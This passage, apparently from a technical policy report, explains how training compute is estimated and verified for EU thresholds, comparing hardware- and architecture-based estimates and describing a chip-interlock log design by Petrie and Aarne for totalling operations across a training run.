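where N is the number of chips, L is how long they were used in seconds, H is the peak throughput of one chip, and U is the average utilization. With U set to 1, this is the running-time bound.

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, where one pass includes both the forward and the backward calculation. For large dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the annex gives the approximation

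C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes about four. One of the annex's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Developers may use either method, or another one, provided they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. That margin is wide for a model near the threshold. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have a true total of up to 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within it. If the developer's chips had an activity bound of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the regulator could rule out a total that high.

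The hardware-based method depends heavily on the utilization, U. The annex assumes 50% for both models it estimates this way. At 25%, the average in NVIDIA's 608 training jobs, the estimate for the billion-parameter model would fall from 6.5 × 10^23 to about 3.3 × 10^23. A developer who guesses U could easily miss the 30% target.

The Commission also defines which work belongs in the total. If a developer generates training data that isn't publicly accessible, all the computation used to generate it counts, including for samples the developer discards. Evaluating the finished model and training a separate reward model to score its answers don't count. A meter would record all of this work if it ran on metered chips. The metered total can therefore be well above the legal one, which does no harm in the first stage but may require the operator to produce records in the second.

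The annex doesn't require developers to use both methods on the same model. It estimates the training compute of eight models, six from their architecture and two from their hardware, so it never compares the methods.

### Comparing two estimates of the same run

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Training Compute Thresholds* that developers report both hardware-based and architecture-based estimates. Their external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, doesn't represent the Commission's position. They compared 23 pairs of estimates from a database run by the research institute Epoch AI and found that the two figures differed by a factor of 1.4 on average (standard deviation 0.68).

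That is a large spread for an average of 1.4. If every ratio is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, so that none is below 1, at least one pair must have differed by a factor of about 2.5 or more. This exceeds the maximum difference of a factor of two that the study cites from earlier work. The 1.4 also isn't an overcount factor for an activity meter, because neither of the estimates it compares is a reading from such a meter.

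Erben and colleagues suggest using the hardware-based estimate as a "natural ceiling check" on the software's figure, because that estimate usually covers all the computation on the chips. In the 288-chip training job at NVIDIA, the software's figure was about twice the estimate from tensor-core activity, so the software's figure had to be wrong.

The check works only if the two estimates are independent, and they may not be if the developer uses MFU for U in the hardware-based formula. MFU is the software's estimate of the required operations divided by N × L × H, so multiplying it by N × L × H gives the software's estimate again. In the 288-chip job, both methods would have given the same wrong answer unless the developer had taken U from tensor-core activity.

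A hardware-based estimate can also be too low to serve as a ceiling. The assumed utilization may be below the true one. Erben and colleagues also point out that the estimate can't include work on chips the developer has no access to, such as those behind another company's AI service. For chips that work in several formats at once, they recommend using the peak throughput of the shortest format, which may overestimate the total.

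Erben and colleagues would compare the geometric mean of the two estimates, the square root of their product, with the legal threshold. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is about 18% above the lower one. Averaging makes sense when either estimate could be too high or too low, but it loses the advantage of having a ceiling. If the hardware-based estimate is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and a developer understates the architecture-based one as 7 × 10^24, the geometric mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold.

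The study's annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which is lower than the geometric mean whenever the two estimates differ. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean just below it.

Under the two-stage rule, an operator whose bound is above the limit has to show why the true total is lower. The regulator doesn't average the two readings, and it accepts a smaller number only if it can verify it. Erben and colleagues would similarly treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, and smaller but significant gaps as a reason to look more closely.

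### From chip readings to a training-run total

A threshold applies to a whole training run, but each meter covers only one chip. Adding up every meter at a site can count unrelated work and miss chips used elsewhere. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a verifiable "receipt" to each intermediate result, so that a verifier can trace the final model back to its random starting point and add up the operations that contributed to the model.

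Petrie and Aarne describe in more detail how this could work. Their design has an interlock, a secure component that handles all the data entering and leaving a chip. The interlock keeps a log of every chip whose work could have influenced the data on its own chip, with the latest count it has received for each. The procedure is:

1. The operator turns each chip off and on again to clear its memory.
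2. The interlock creates a new session ID for its chip and sets the count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock sends its whole log with the data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, the interlock keeps the higher of the two counts.

Keeping the higher count works because a chip's count can only rise, so the higher figure is the more recent one and already includes the lower one. Petrie and Aarne illustrate the problem this solves with two chips. Chip A executes 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which executes 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a single total, chip A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the total is correct. The last row of this table extends their example:

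| Step | Chip A's log | Chip B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A executes 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B executes 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| A executes 500 more and sends the result to B | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 |

Both chips end with a total of 3,500 FLOP. In the last step, chip B replaces the old figure of 2,000 with 2,500 instead of adding the two.

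Each entry needs about 28 bytes, so a log of one million chips would take roughly 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips usually send each other. In some networks, one chip could also summarize the counts of a group.

The log can overcount a training run's operations because it includes everything a chip has done since the session began. If a chip answered users' questions before joining the run, the total would include those operations too, unless the operator restarted the chip first.

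Petrie and Aarne note that the final model's log may also omit work towards messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate training data. Suppose 100 chips each generate and score one sample, and only ten send theirs on. The log could omit the other 90 chips' work, although the EU's guidelines would count it if the data wasn't public.

Data from outside the metered system is a bigger loophole, because a developer could use it to bring in the results of an earlier training run without that run's log. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could confirm where the data came from, or that the chips could accept it only after a delay. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run, a delay of about three months would make it slow to continue a finished run while presenting it as a new one.

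### Using either kind of reading in the log

The log doesn't depend on how each chip measures its work. Petrie and Aarne list performance counters, scans of the executed programs and estimates from power use as possible sources of the measurement. A chip's entry could be either its activity bound or its executed-operation count, since both only go up.

Let E_j be the operations that chip j executed and k_j its overcount factor. With activity bounds, the total in the log is

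T = sum(k_j × E_j).

If every chip's reading is too high by the same factor k, then the total reading is T = k × sum(E_j), where E_j is the number of operations chip j executed. The total is also too high by a factor of k, and neither using more chips nor keeping the higher count for each chip changes that. If the factors differ, the total is too high by their average, weighted by how many operations each chip executed. T is still an upper bound as long as no chip's reading is too low.

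Suppose a developer uses one group of chips to train a model and another to generate private training data for it:

| Chips | Executed, FLOP | Overcount factor | Activity bound, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8 × 10^24 | 1.05 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Generating data | 1 × 10^24 | 6 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Total | 9 × 10^24 | 1.6 | 1.44 × 10^25 |

The bound is above the EU's threshold, mostly because the chips that generate data have a high overcount factor. The developer could submit executed-operation counts for those chips alone. The log's total would then be 9.4 × 10^24, with 8.4 × 10^24 from the training chips' bounds and 1 × 10^24 from the data-generating chips' counts. This total is still an upper bound if the counts are correct, and it is below the threshold. The regulator would have to check the weights only for the instructions used to generate data, and the developer wouldn't have to disclose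 detailed counts from the training chips.
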